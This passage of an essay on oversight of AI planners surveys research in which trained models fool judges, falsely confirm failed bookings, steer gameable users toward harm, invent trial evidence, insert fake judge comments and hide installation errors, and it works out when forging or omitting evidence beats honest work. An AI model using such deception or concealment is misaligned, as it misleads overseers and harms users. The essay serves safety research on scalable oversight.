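Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training had lower fooled fractions at the end. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14. The fraction was about 0.4 for the best judge and nearly 1 for the worst ones. Even the best judge went from accepting about a fifth of wrong answers to accepting about half. Across model families, a judge's size predicted its fooled fraction poorly. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained by different developers, had fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

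The errors were ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 8 and Quincy draws 28. The planner's solution gets each number right but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The best judge accepted it, although adding up the three numbers would have exposed the error.

One of Wang's checks affects how to read other studies of this kind. Planners usually answer with some randomness, and the accuracy of these random samples rose early in training in 11 of the 12 pairs. In one pair it rose 23 points in 50 steps, but when the planner always took its most probable next word, accuracy rose only 3.5 points over the same steps, too little to tell from chance. The samples had mostly converged on answers the planner was already most likely to give. Rewarding correct answers had the same early effect. This helps someone who uses one sampled answer, but the planner hadn't learned to solve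 problems it couldn't solve before, and in most pairs the gain faded as training continued.

### Which of the reviewer's mistakes spread

A reviewer's error rate doesn't show how much a planner will learn from the errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models, in 814 runs with various judges, to answer factual questions from memory or admit that they didn't know. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, and the error didn't spread to other questions.

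A judge's consistent errors did spread to new questions. After one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the planner refused to answer 98 percent of new questions of that kind. It could still name the capitals, since it got 94 percent of them right when the researchers blocked it from saying "I don't know". The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or refusal rates.

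These were wrongful rejections, so extending the result to wrongful approvals is an inference, though a plausible one. It fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that planners learn to exploit the flaws that work in their favor most often. If the water board misreads one summary in fifty at random, a planner can learn little from the errors. But if the board's form has no line for water at the tap, it lets through every plan that saves money at the expense of water at the tap, and a planner can learn that pattern.

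A fall in correctness also doesn't have to involve deception. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length in its answers to yes-or-no legal questions. Its accuracy fell from chance (50 percent) to 7 percent, nearly all because of missing answers. The responses grew so long that they often hit the length limit before reaching the line where the answer belonged, and the share with a proper answer dropped from 90 to 11 percent. Anyone looking for the answer would notice straight away that it was missing.

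### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Optimizing for approval has also gone wrong in a public product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained soon afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it, but a few expert testers thought its manner seemed off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the new version despite the testers' concerns.

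This case is less informative than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of correctness before and after. It does show that users' approval of a system can rise while the system gets worse for them. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, who doubt the evidence from the reading task, accept that training on users' ratings has had such effects in practice, but they regard training on annotators' ratings as a different case.

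People also noticed the fault quickly. Each rating covered a single reply, and a flattering reply can please the person who gets it, but the pattern became obvious once many people compared their replies.

### When approval and correctness rise together

Much of the difference between these results comes from whether the reviewer checks what correctness depends on and whether the planner can succeed honestly.

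| | Planner could do better honestly | Planner had little honest room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer checked what matters** | Reading with the full story: accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% | Arithmetic without reasoning, with a judge that solved each problem itself: accuracy flat, almost no wrong answers passed |
| **Reviewer did not** | Wang's larger planner: acceptance rose, with no clear gain in accuracy | Reading with shortened stories, and arithmetic without reasoning: approval rose, accuracy did not |

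When the reviewer checks the work, a planner that can't do the task scores badly and so does little harm. Without that checking, even a planner that can do the task may not give correct answers, because the reward doesn't favour a correct answer over one that only looks correct. A capable planner still does less damage by producing fewer wrong answers, as in Zhou's arithmetic task with reasoning. The evidence for this pattern comes from small models and a few tasks, and several things changed at once in the condition with the best result.

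*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also reports a favourable result with a well-informed judge. It adapts a method for grading factual answers in which the judge compares each answer with a known correct one. People checked 200 of the judge's verdicts, half from before training and half from after, and agreed with 92 percent overall and 95 percent of those from after training. Agreement should have fallen if the planner had been learning to fool the judge.

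Giving the reviewer access to the facts meets only part of the first condition. Zhou's judge was given each problem in full and could nearly always solve it, yet it approved most wrong answers until it had to commit to an answer of its own. The people in the reading study had the passage but not enough time to go through it.

All these experiments use wrong answers in place of harmful plans, which can make the danger look either smaller or larger than it is. A wrong answer fails at the reviewer's task, so the planner has to make it look like a success. The corrosion plan, by contrast, does save the 2 percent. Its figures are true, its argument is sound as far as it goes, and it needs no invented quotations. In this respect, hiding a harm can be easier than defending a wrong answer, so the experiments may understate the danger.

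These experiments may overstate the risk of hidden harms in another respect, because wrong answers are common in their tasks. A planner that guesses between two options is wrong half the time, and Zhou's planner was wrong four times in five. Serious hidden harms could be far rarer among the plans that a competent planner drafts.

The researchers also had to choose tasks with an answer key so that they could measure correctness. The right answer was in the passage or followed from the numbers in the problem, so a reviewer with enough time and care could have found it. But a reviewer could not discover the lead from the water board's two-page summary, however long they studied it, because the presence of lead depends on the pipes.

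## Whether hiding a harm costs the planner anything

The corrosion plan lost no points by hiding its harm, but other harms are harder to hide. A planner might have to write a report that nobody can follow, or invent test results that agree with other people's records, and either could lower the plan's score. Plans with hidden harms have a score advantage only if the planner gains more by neglecting something the board can't see than it loses by hiding the harm. Even a half-point difference in either direction matters, because its effect grows as the search gets longer.

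### Omission, complexity and false evidence

The easiest way to hide a harm is to leave it out. The planner may not even have identified the harm, and the omission lowers the plan's score only if the reviewer notices it and marks the plan down. For example, a board member who has read about lead in another town's water might ask why the summary doesn't mention the taps.

Complexity can hide a harm even when the report includes it. The lead might appear as one coefficient in a 300-page model of the pipe network that the board has only an afternoon to read. Reviewers who dislike what they can't follow will lower the plan's score, but perhaps not by much. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, reviewers approved more of the planner's programs after training, even though the programs were harder to read. A board could deter planners from hiding harms this way by rejecting every plan it couldn't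 explain in its own words, but it would also reject good plans for complicated systems.

Inventing evidence can go wrong in more ways than leaving it out. Forged tap readings must vary between streets and seasons as real ones do, agree with other records, and match any fresh sample somebody takes. A human forger would need time and probably accomplices. A language model can write a false figure as easily as a true one, so its main difficulties are keeping the figures consistent and the risk that somebody checks them. If nobody checks, inventing evidence is almost as easy for the model as leaving it out.

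### What neglect frees up

A planner that is free to cause unseen harm has every option a careful planner has, and some others. The utility could replace its pumps and also stop adding the chemical. If neither saving reduces the other, the combined plan cuts costs by 4 percent and looks better than the pump plan alone. A planner can turn many good plans into higher-scoring harmful ones in this way, as long as the harm frees money or effort and the reviewer gives credit for how the planner uses it.

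Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this as a problem of limited resources. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and improving one eventually means giving up some of another. A robot maximises a score that depends on only some of these attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unscored attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an unscored attribute a little and using the freed resources to improve a scored one.

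Suppose the utility has 10 units of effort to divide between saving money, which the board scores, and protecting the pipes, which it doesn't. Each unit put into saving is worth one point. Five units protect the pipes fully, and moving $x$ of those five to saving does $x^2/2$ points of harm, because the utility skips the least important repairs first.

| Units on saving | Units on the pipes | Score | True value |
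|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2.5 |

Moving the first unit does more good than harm. Moving the second cancels that gain, and the highest-scoring plan, which moves all five, does more harm than good even though the planner hasn't lied or forged anything.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The highest score comes from about 7.1 of each scored attribute and none of the others. Compared with that balance, this raises the score from 10 to 14 but lowers the total from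 20 to 14. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the optimization starting with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same happened whichever attributes they scored.

They also show when the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each further improvement is worth less or takes more resources than the last. It must also be possible for at least one unscored attribute to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any score that leaves something out eventually leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes, whatever optimization method the robot uses.

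This describes the end of a complete optimization, but many real searches stop much earlier. The argument is also weaker while there is waste to eliminate. The pump plan saved electricity that the utility had been wasting, so nobody lost anything. While such improvements remain, a planner can raise its score honestly, although the score doesn't make it try them before neglect. Once it has used them up, neglect is the main way left to score higher. That fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation took hold only on hard problems, where honest success was rare.

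The harm can also be far larger than the benefit it brings. A planner that gets no credit for the pipes would ruin them to save a single dollar. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot might be this wasteful, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. They get better results by assuming that the robot damages unscored attributes only as far as this benefits the scored ones. People can then score whatever currently matters most and change the score as conditions change. In the table, the board would reward saving until the sixth unit and then begin to reward work on the pipes, because from there a unit is worth more on the pipes than on further saving. Another remedy is to forbid any change to the unscored attributes, but this requires a way to protect things that nobody has listed.

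A score that covers the final goal can still lead to neglect if it also gives slight credit for a step on the way. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system that maximises its average score stays at the intermediate step, collecting the credit, and does not go on to the goal. A utility that earned a few points for every inspection might likewise keep inspecting its old pipes and never replace them.

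Economists know the same problem from the design of pay. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with two tasks whose employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. If the employer needs both done, the best contract can be a fixed salary, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching whatever the tests leave out.

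Carrying out only the highest-scoring plan is nearly the opposite of paying a fixed salary. For an AI planner, the closest equivalents to a salary are a short search and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both rely on the planner to produce decent plans before any selection, much as a salary relies on the worker's willingness to work.

### Setting the gain against the cost

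The two amounts combine simply:

$$\text{net score advantage} = \text{visible benefit gained by neglecting the unseen} \;-\; \text{cost of concealment}.$$

Suppose the pump plan alone scores 8 out of 10, and also stopping the chemical would save enough to add a point. Whether the combined plan scores higher than the pump plan depends on the board's rules.

| The board's rules | Visible benefit | Cost of concealment | Net advantage |
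|---|---|---|---|
| No question about the taps; credit for every extra saving | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| No question about the taps; no credit beyond 2 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tap readings required and compared with official records | 1 | about 2 | about −1 |

In the last row, forging the readings uses up 0.2 points' worth of the saving, and the board has a 20 percent chance of catching the forgery and giving the plan zero. The plan scores 8.8 if the forgery goes undetected, so its average score is about 7, one point below the pump plan's score.

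That average matters more in training than in selection. Under RL, a planner that loses a point on average by forging should learn to forge less often. A search over finished plans keeps only the best one, and catching a forged plan rules out only that draft, so the average loss no longer protects the board. If the planner submits five forged plans and the board has an independent 20 percent chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all five is about 1 in 3,000. If it misses any of them, a forged plan scoring 8.8 beats the honest plan's 8.

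If the board discovered a forgery, it could treat that as evidence about the planner and reject everything else the planner submitted. A planner that forged five plans would then have about a 33 percent chance of getting all five past the board, so it would do better to forge fewer. Real checks may also work better than this example assumes, because a comparison that exposes one set of invented readings will often expose the others.

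### A reviewer who suspects an omission

So far, the planner has been penalized for an omission only if the reviewer asks about the missing topic. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when the reviewer accounts for the possibility that the record is incomplete.

In the main example, an AI assistant installs software, and the reviewer sees only a log of messages. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver, which is worth 10 points if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages. The reviewer dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so a hidden failure scores a further $r$ points lower.

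If the installation fails and the error appears in the log, the whole job is worth $1 - 5 = -4$, and the reviewer rates it accordingly. If the assistant discards the error, the log shows only the driver. It would look the same if the assistant had stopped after the driver, which is worth 1. A reviewer who thinks there is a probability $p$ that the log hides a failure therefore gives it

$$1 - p\,(5 + r).$$

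Hiding the failure pays when this is more than −4, that is, when

$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If $r$ is 1, hiding a failure benefits the planner unless the reviewer is more than 83 percent sure that one is hidden. The threshold falls to 50 percent if $r$ is 5 and to 10 percent if $r$ is 45. A mildly suspicious reviewer therefore deters the omission only by objecting strongly to concealment itself.

Lang and colleagues call the result *deceptive inflation*. A planner shows it relative to a reference planner if the reviewer overrates its work more on average and its apparent score is also higher. The definition doesn't require intent. With an even chance of a successful installation, $r = 1$ and a suspicion of 50 percent, the assistant learns to discard errors, and the reviewer overrates its work by 1.5 points on average.

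More suspicion would stop the hiding, but it can also push the assistant toward a worse plan when it has nothing to hide. Suppose the installation has only a 10 percent chance of success. The assistant should then stop after the driver, for a value of 1, because attempting the installation is worth −2.5 on average, including the driver's point. But a reviewer who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure rates the honest stop at $1 - 0.9 \times 6 = -4.4$. The assistant gets a better rating by attempting the installation with all messages visible, even though this loses 3.5 points of real value on average.

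This is *overjustification*, in which a planner reduces how much the reviewer underrates its work but does work of lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their second example can produce either failure, depending on how the reviewer interprets silence. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a package of mathematical tools. The installer normally prints nothing when it succeeds, but the assistant can ask for a long log, which the reviewer would rather not read. Suppose the installation has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and the long log carries a one-point penalty. If the reviewer thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that silence means success, the assistant learns to skip the installation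 and take the credit. If the reviewer thinks the chance is lower, the assistant installs NumPy and produces the unwanted log. Ordinary training never selects the best behaviour, which is to install NumPy without the log.

A general result lies behind these examples. For any planner,

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{average overrating} - \text{average underrating}.$$

Suppose no planner both looks best to the reviewer and is best. The planner that looks best then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the one that is best, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. The reviewer must therefore overrate it more (deceptive inflation), underrate it less (overjustification), or both. The theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the reviewer sees. It doesn't establish how often the best-looking planner differs from the best one, or how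 large the loss is when they differ.

The gap disappears if the reviewer knows exactly how the planner behaves and reasons perfectly about each log. A board that knew how often its planner had left out serious harms could mark down a summary that mentions none by the right amount on average. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic. They also tried giving the learning system a simulated reviewer's interpretation of each log, so that it could allow for what the reviewer hadn't seen. The system then found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, whereas ordinary training found it in none. With a real reviewer, somebody would first have to work out how that reviewer interprets each log.

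The model covers omission but leaves out false evidence, because the log depends only on what happened and not on what the assistant claims.

### Hiding harms from the users who won't object

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a planner that can make false claims. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it to produce the best-rated replies more often and the worst-rated ones less often.

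In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a table or a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the chatbot reports the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should go at all, or to continue as if it had never tried to book. A false confirmation scores much higher than reporting the error because the user rates the reply long before arriving at the restaurant. The user discovers the missing booking only after giving the rating, so the discovery has no effect on training.

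In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. Before training, it almost always behaved well in most of the settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

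Williams and colleagues then made only some users *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could get good ratings from them. The chatbot held therapy-like conversations and had notes on each user's character and history. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the others proper advice. After this training, it responded to two versions of a man who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. It offered help with his anger to the version described as independent, but told the version described as gullible that the people around him were to blame.

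Targeting greatly reduces the rating a planner gives up to conceal a harm. If 2 percent of users are gameable, and harmful encouragement gains one rating point from each of them and loses one from anybody else, offering it to everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, so training would discourage it. Offering it only to the gameable users would raise the average by 0.02. Targeting also hides the behaviour from general tests. On standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original.

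A planner that knew which board member would score a proposal could tailor its omissions to that member's blind spots. This is harder with paid raters, because a model usually doesn't know who will rate its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

Attempts to discourage the behaviour had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking task, this could stop the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as harmful. Adding ordinary safety training throughout did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores.

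All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the gameable ones would rate harmful replies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find a small group of exploitable users, but it isn't good evidence of how many such people exist or how they would respond.

### Training a model to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of whether using false evidence helps a persuader. The study used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. One language model acted as prosecutor and presented arguments over three rounds. Another acted as juror and reported how likely it was to convict. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, whether or not its claims came from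 the list, and added a small bonus for correct formatting.

Wei and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors and tested them on 100 trials not used in training. One juror was stubborn and began with a 10 percent chance of convicting. Training increased the smaller model's average gain in that chance from 49 to 86 percentage points, and the larger model's from 37 to 86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the models used over 25 percent more kinds of misaligned tactic, such as distorting the evidence and pressuring the juror. The smaller model invented something in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror, compared with 73 percent of trials with a neutral one.

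To see which tactics worked, Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 persuasion attempts by the two models, using a list of 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned tactics. After adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and its instructions, they found that distortion, pressure and invented evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading a juror. In this setting, then, these tactics seem to have had a positive score advantage. Some honest tactics, including logical argument, were also associated with success. These correlations don't establish how much each tactic contributed, but they suggest that the models had honest ways to persuade and still invented evidence.

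A human liar has to remember which claims are false, but these models didn't seem to have to. Wei and colleagues showed them invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact of the case. As training went on, the models wrongly accepted more of the same claims, and they did worse when asked in the middle of their own argument. Some of the inventions were therefore probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognising invented claims, yet they used nearly as many misaligned tactics as before. The reward still favoured persuasion by any means, so failing to recognise inventions was only part of the problem.

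Instructions had little lasting effect either. Before RL, giving the models definitions of acceptable and misaligned tactics reduced misaligned tactics by 6 percent in the smaller model and 14 percent in the larger one, but these tactics soon returned during training. Sometimes a model's written reasoning labeled a tactic as forbidden, but its argument used the tactic anyway.

Wei and colleagues had more success when they penalized the tactics directly. A judge read each attempt, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 from its reward for each kind of misaligned tactic the judge found, as much as it would gain by raising the chance of conviction by 30 percentage points. Over 200 training steps, the number of misaligned tactics fell by 57 percent in the smaller model and 55 percent in the larger one. Pressure tactics fell more than distortion and invention did. Persuasiveness improved by only 27 and 26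 percent, compared with about 75 and 130 percent in the earlier runs without the penalty or the added definitions. Both measures improved more when training started from examples of honest persuasion by a stronger model. The larger model then used 60 percent fewer misaligned tactics and became 49 percent more persuasive.

These prosecutors are small models, and people might be harder to persuade than the simulated juror. Wei and colleagues do cite a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. A more specific concern is that the same model served as the juror, the judge that set the penalty, and the auditor that later counted misaligned tactics. Any distortion that this model missed would have been neither penalised nor counted.

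## Whether longer and better-aided review makes good work the easier route

Hiding a harm takes more effort when the reviewer looks harder. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the optimist therefore expects doing good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer once reviews are long and include informed critics. The pessimist expects little change until the reviewer is nearly perfect.

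### How strict the review has to be

Each side can be right about some tasks. Suppose a good plan takes a planner $g$ times as much effort as a disguised failure, and the reviewer approves every good plan and a share $q$ of the disguised failures. The planner needs $1/q$ disguised failures, on average, to get one approved. Good work is therefore the easier route when

$$q < \frac{1}{g}.$$

In training, the planner writes $g$ disguised failures for each good plan. If each hour of review catches half of the remaining disguised failures, the review time needed grows slowly with task difficulty.

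| Effort for good work, compared with a disguised failure | Disguised failures the reviewer can afford to pass | Hours of review needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 in 3 | about 2 |
| 100 times | 1 in 100 | about 7 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 20 |

A mediocre reviewer is good enough for the task in the top row. The task in the bottom row needs a nearly perfect reviewer, as the pessimist expects, but a reviewer given twenty hours would be that good.

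The halving is the doubtful assumption. Suppose 2 percent of disguised failures have a flaw that this reviewer would never find. Then $q$ can't fall below 2 percent, and if good work takes more than 50 times the effort of a disguised failure, no amount of extra review time makes good work the easier route. Training would also make that kind of failure more common. The water board would catch nothing by spending more hours rereading the two-page summary, but a critic who asked for a sample from a kitchen tap could expose the corrosion plan in an afternoon.

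The made-up numbers in the discussion fit the same formula. Five years of expert study cuts the $2^{300}$ persuasive proposals to $2^{150}$, still far more than the $2^{100}$ correct ones. A reviewer with five years therefore passes one persuasive proposal in $2^{150}$, but would have to pass fewer than one in $2^{200}$ if the planner drew evenly from the persuasive proposals. The numbers are discouraging mainly because of this assumption of an even draw, which is the weak point of the counting argument. If the planner instead wrote a hundred disguised failures for every good proposal, the seven halvings in the table would be enough.

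The experiments with human reviewers mostly tested short reviews. Wen and colleagues gave their readers three minutes, and approval of wrong answers rose, as both sides would have predicted. METR's comparison of automatic tests with project maintainers is closer to a test of longer review. The maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, but nobody had trained the models that wrote those fixes to get past maintainers.

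### Checking compared with making

The optimist says checking is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science, even where nobody has stated the problem formally. His opponent replies that these fields have precise definitions. He says checking stops being easy for physicists too when they lack such a definition, and that alignment research doesn't have its definitions yet. The optimist answers that people can also recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one, even if recognising it takes some work.

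A participant who thinks people are too easily convinced by informal arguments brought up AES, a widely used standard cipher, as a test case. Cryptographers spent decades learning what kinds of attack a cipher must withstand, and he guesses that designing AES with that knowledge took about a tenth as long. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. He says that if people ever learned to recognise a secure cipher for certain, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

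The reply is that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than creating one, and recognising an attack is easier than thinking of it. People still make mistakes, but in many historical cases the weaknesses were fairly obvious gaps that somebody would have followed up if labour had been cheap, as AI labour might be.

The two sides are counting different work. Suppose learning what to look for takes 1,000 days, designing a cipher then takes 100 days, and checking a finished one takes 1 day. If there is only one cipher, checking takes 1,001 days in total, far more than designing it. If the learning is spread over a thousand ciphers, checking takes 2 days per cipher, against 100 for design. Checking therefore takes little work per plan when many plans resemble each other and somebody has already learned how plans of that kind fail. An ambitious plan with no precedent is more like the first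 cipher. The participant who raised the example thinks that alignment is harder than cryptography, and that philosophy, where nobody has learned to check reliably, may be the better comparison.

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that choosing a phone is much easier than building one. He grants that there are exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He cares most about whether the tasks people want AI to do are among such exceptions.

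A member of his audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. So how easy it is to forge evidence depends partly on how people set it up. The water board could accept typed tap readings, which a planner can invent, or accept only readings that the laboratory has signed.

All this assumes that nobody chose the work because it could get past the check. A commenter on *Alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning* agrees that judging behaviour is generally easier than producing it, but thinks judging suddenly becomes much harder when a system with bad motives selects its outputs to manipulate the judge. Similarly, a buyer has more trouble judging a phone when the seller knows which faults show up only after the guarantee runs out.

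### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Leike prompted the discussion with an essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and joined in the comments. He relies on people with AI help being better at judging proposals than at writing them, but he doesn't assume that reviewers never make mistakes. He also pointed out that wrong approvals matter much more than wrong rejections.

A board can act on this by requiring several reviewers to agree. Suppose 20 percent of drafts are good, and each reviewer approves 90 percent of the good drafts and 10 percent of the bad ones.

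| Who must approve | Drafts needed per approval | Approved drafts that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.8 | 31% |
| Three reviewers with independent errors | 6.8 | 0.5% |
| Three reviewers who all miss the same 5% of bad drafts | 5.4 | 22% |

If the reviewers' errors are independent, the two extra reviewers nearly eliminate bad approvals, and the planner has to write less than twice as many drafts. If the reviewers share a blind spot, most of the benefit disappears. Zhou's panel of three judges was much closer to the bottom row. A second reviewer therefore helps most by having different information or checking in a different way.

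### Which plans are cheap to check

Formal proofs are the most favourable case. A computer program can verify every step, so making a flawed proof longer or more persuasive doesn't help it pass. People still have to decide whether the theorem covers what they care about, and one participant in the discussion warns that this decision always rests on informal argument. For example, a proof that the plant's water meets every limit would also be valid for the corrosion plan.

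Tested code comes next. Running a program takes seconds, and a developer can add tests when somebody thinks of a new way it could fail. The tests check only the situations they include, which is why maintainers found so many faults in fixes that had passed. A trial can test a physical plan in the same way if the plan's effects show up quickly. For example, the utility can run its new pumps for a month and read the electricity meter.

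Plans are hardest to check when their main effects are social and slow. Suppose a town wants to merge its secondary schools, and a planner predicts that more pupils will finish their education. The result takes a decade to appear, other things change in the meantime, and no one can observe what would have happened without the merger. A critic can dispute the forecast but can't refute it before the vote. The reviewer has to judge the reasoning, so a persuasive forecast is treated much like a correct one. The same difficulty applies to the conceptual alignment research that Carlsmith considers hard to check.

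### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Critics are supposed to help with this kind of reasoning by pointing to the step that fails, but sometimes neither the critic nor the planner knows which step that is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020.

Suppose the planner argues that no street will have lead in its water, using a separate claim about each of 1,000 sections of pipe. Each claim looks 99.9 percent likely to be true. A critic has seen similar plans fail in other towns and is fairly sure the conclusion is wrong, but every section she examines looks fine. If one claim is false, a board with time to investigate ten sections has a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the board approves plans because nobody has found a flaw, it will approve false conclusions. But if it rejects every long argument that a critic distrusts, it will also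 reject sound ones, because they look the same.

This is a hard case for the claim about long review, because the planner needn't put any effort into concealment. It only has to produce arguments too large for anyone to search, whether or not it knows they are false. A participant in the original discussion raises the related question of how people who keep looking for hidden flaws, and for flaws in the objections, can know when it is safe to stop and carry out the plan.

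In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution. The critic gives a probability for each supporting claim instead of having to find the flaw. The planner must then pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and argue about that one. In the pipe example, the critic can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent, so the board has no reason to accept the conclusion. A planner that doesn't know which sections are sound can't show that any particular probability is too low.

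They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The pipe argument isn't stable, because raising each claim's probability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would raise the chance that all are true from 37 to 90 percent. An honest planner would need a stable argument, such as one backed by tap samples, and some true conclusions may not have one.

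### Training a planner against a critic

Debate is meant to give the reviewer an informed critic who has a reason to object. One model gives an answer, another attacks it, and a judge that may be less capable than both decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of earlier trials as mixed. Short debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on a reading task. Later work found that strong human debaters helped but GPT-4 didn't. Results were better when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

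Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both the planner and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The task was to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not train. It could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself, slightly more than the planner at first, but the planner soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The planner's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against the planner. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where it supplied the reward.

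Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The planner learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured how informative the verdicts were with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy would have been misleading because a judge that approved everything would score 75 percent if 75 percent of the answers were right.

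| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. That is a gain of only 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't ruin the planner if training runs too long.

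In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the planner to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training for the judge's approval brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before. They suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win, as the optimist would predict. But training can easily override an instruction, and they didn't test a planner that had learned to mislead.

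Debate worked only with restrictions. In early trials with no word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players.

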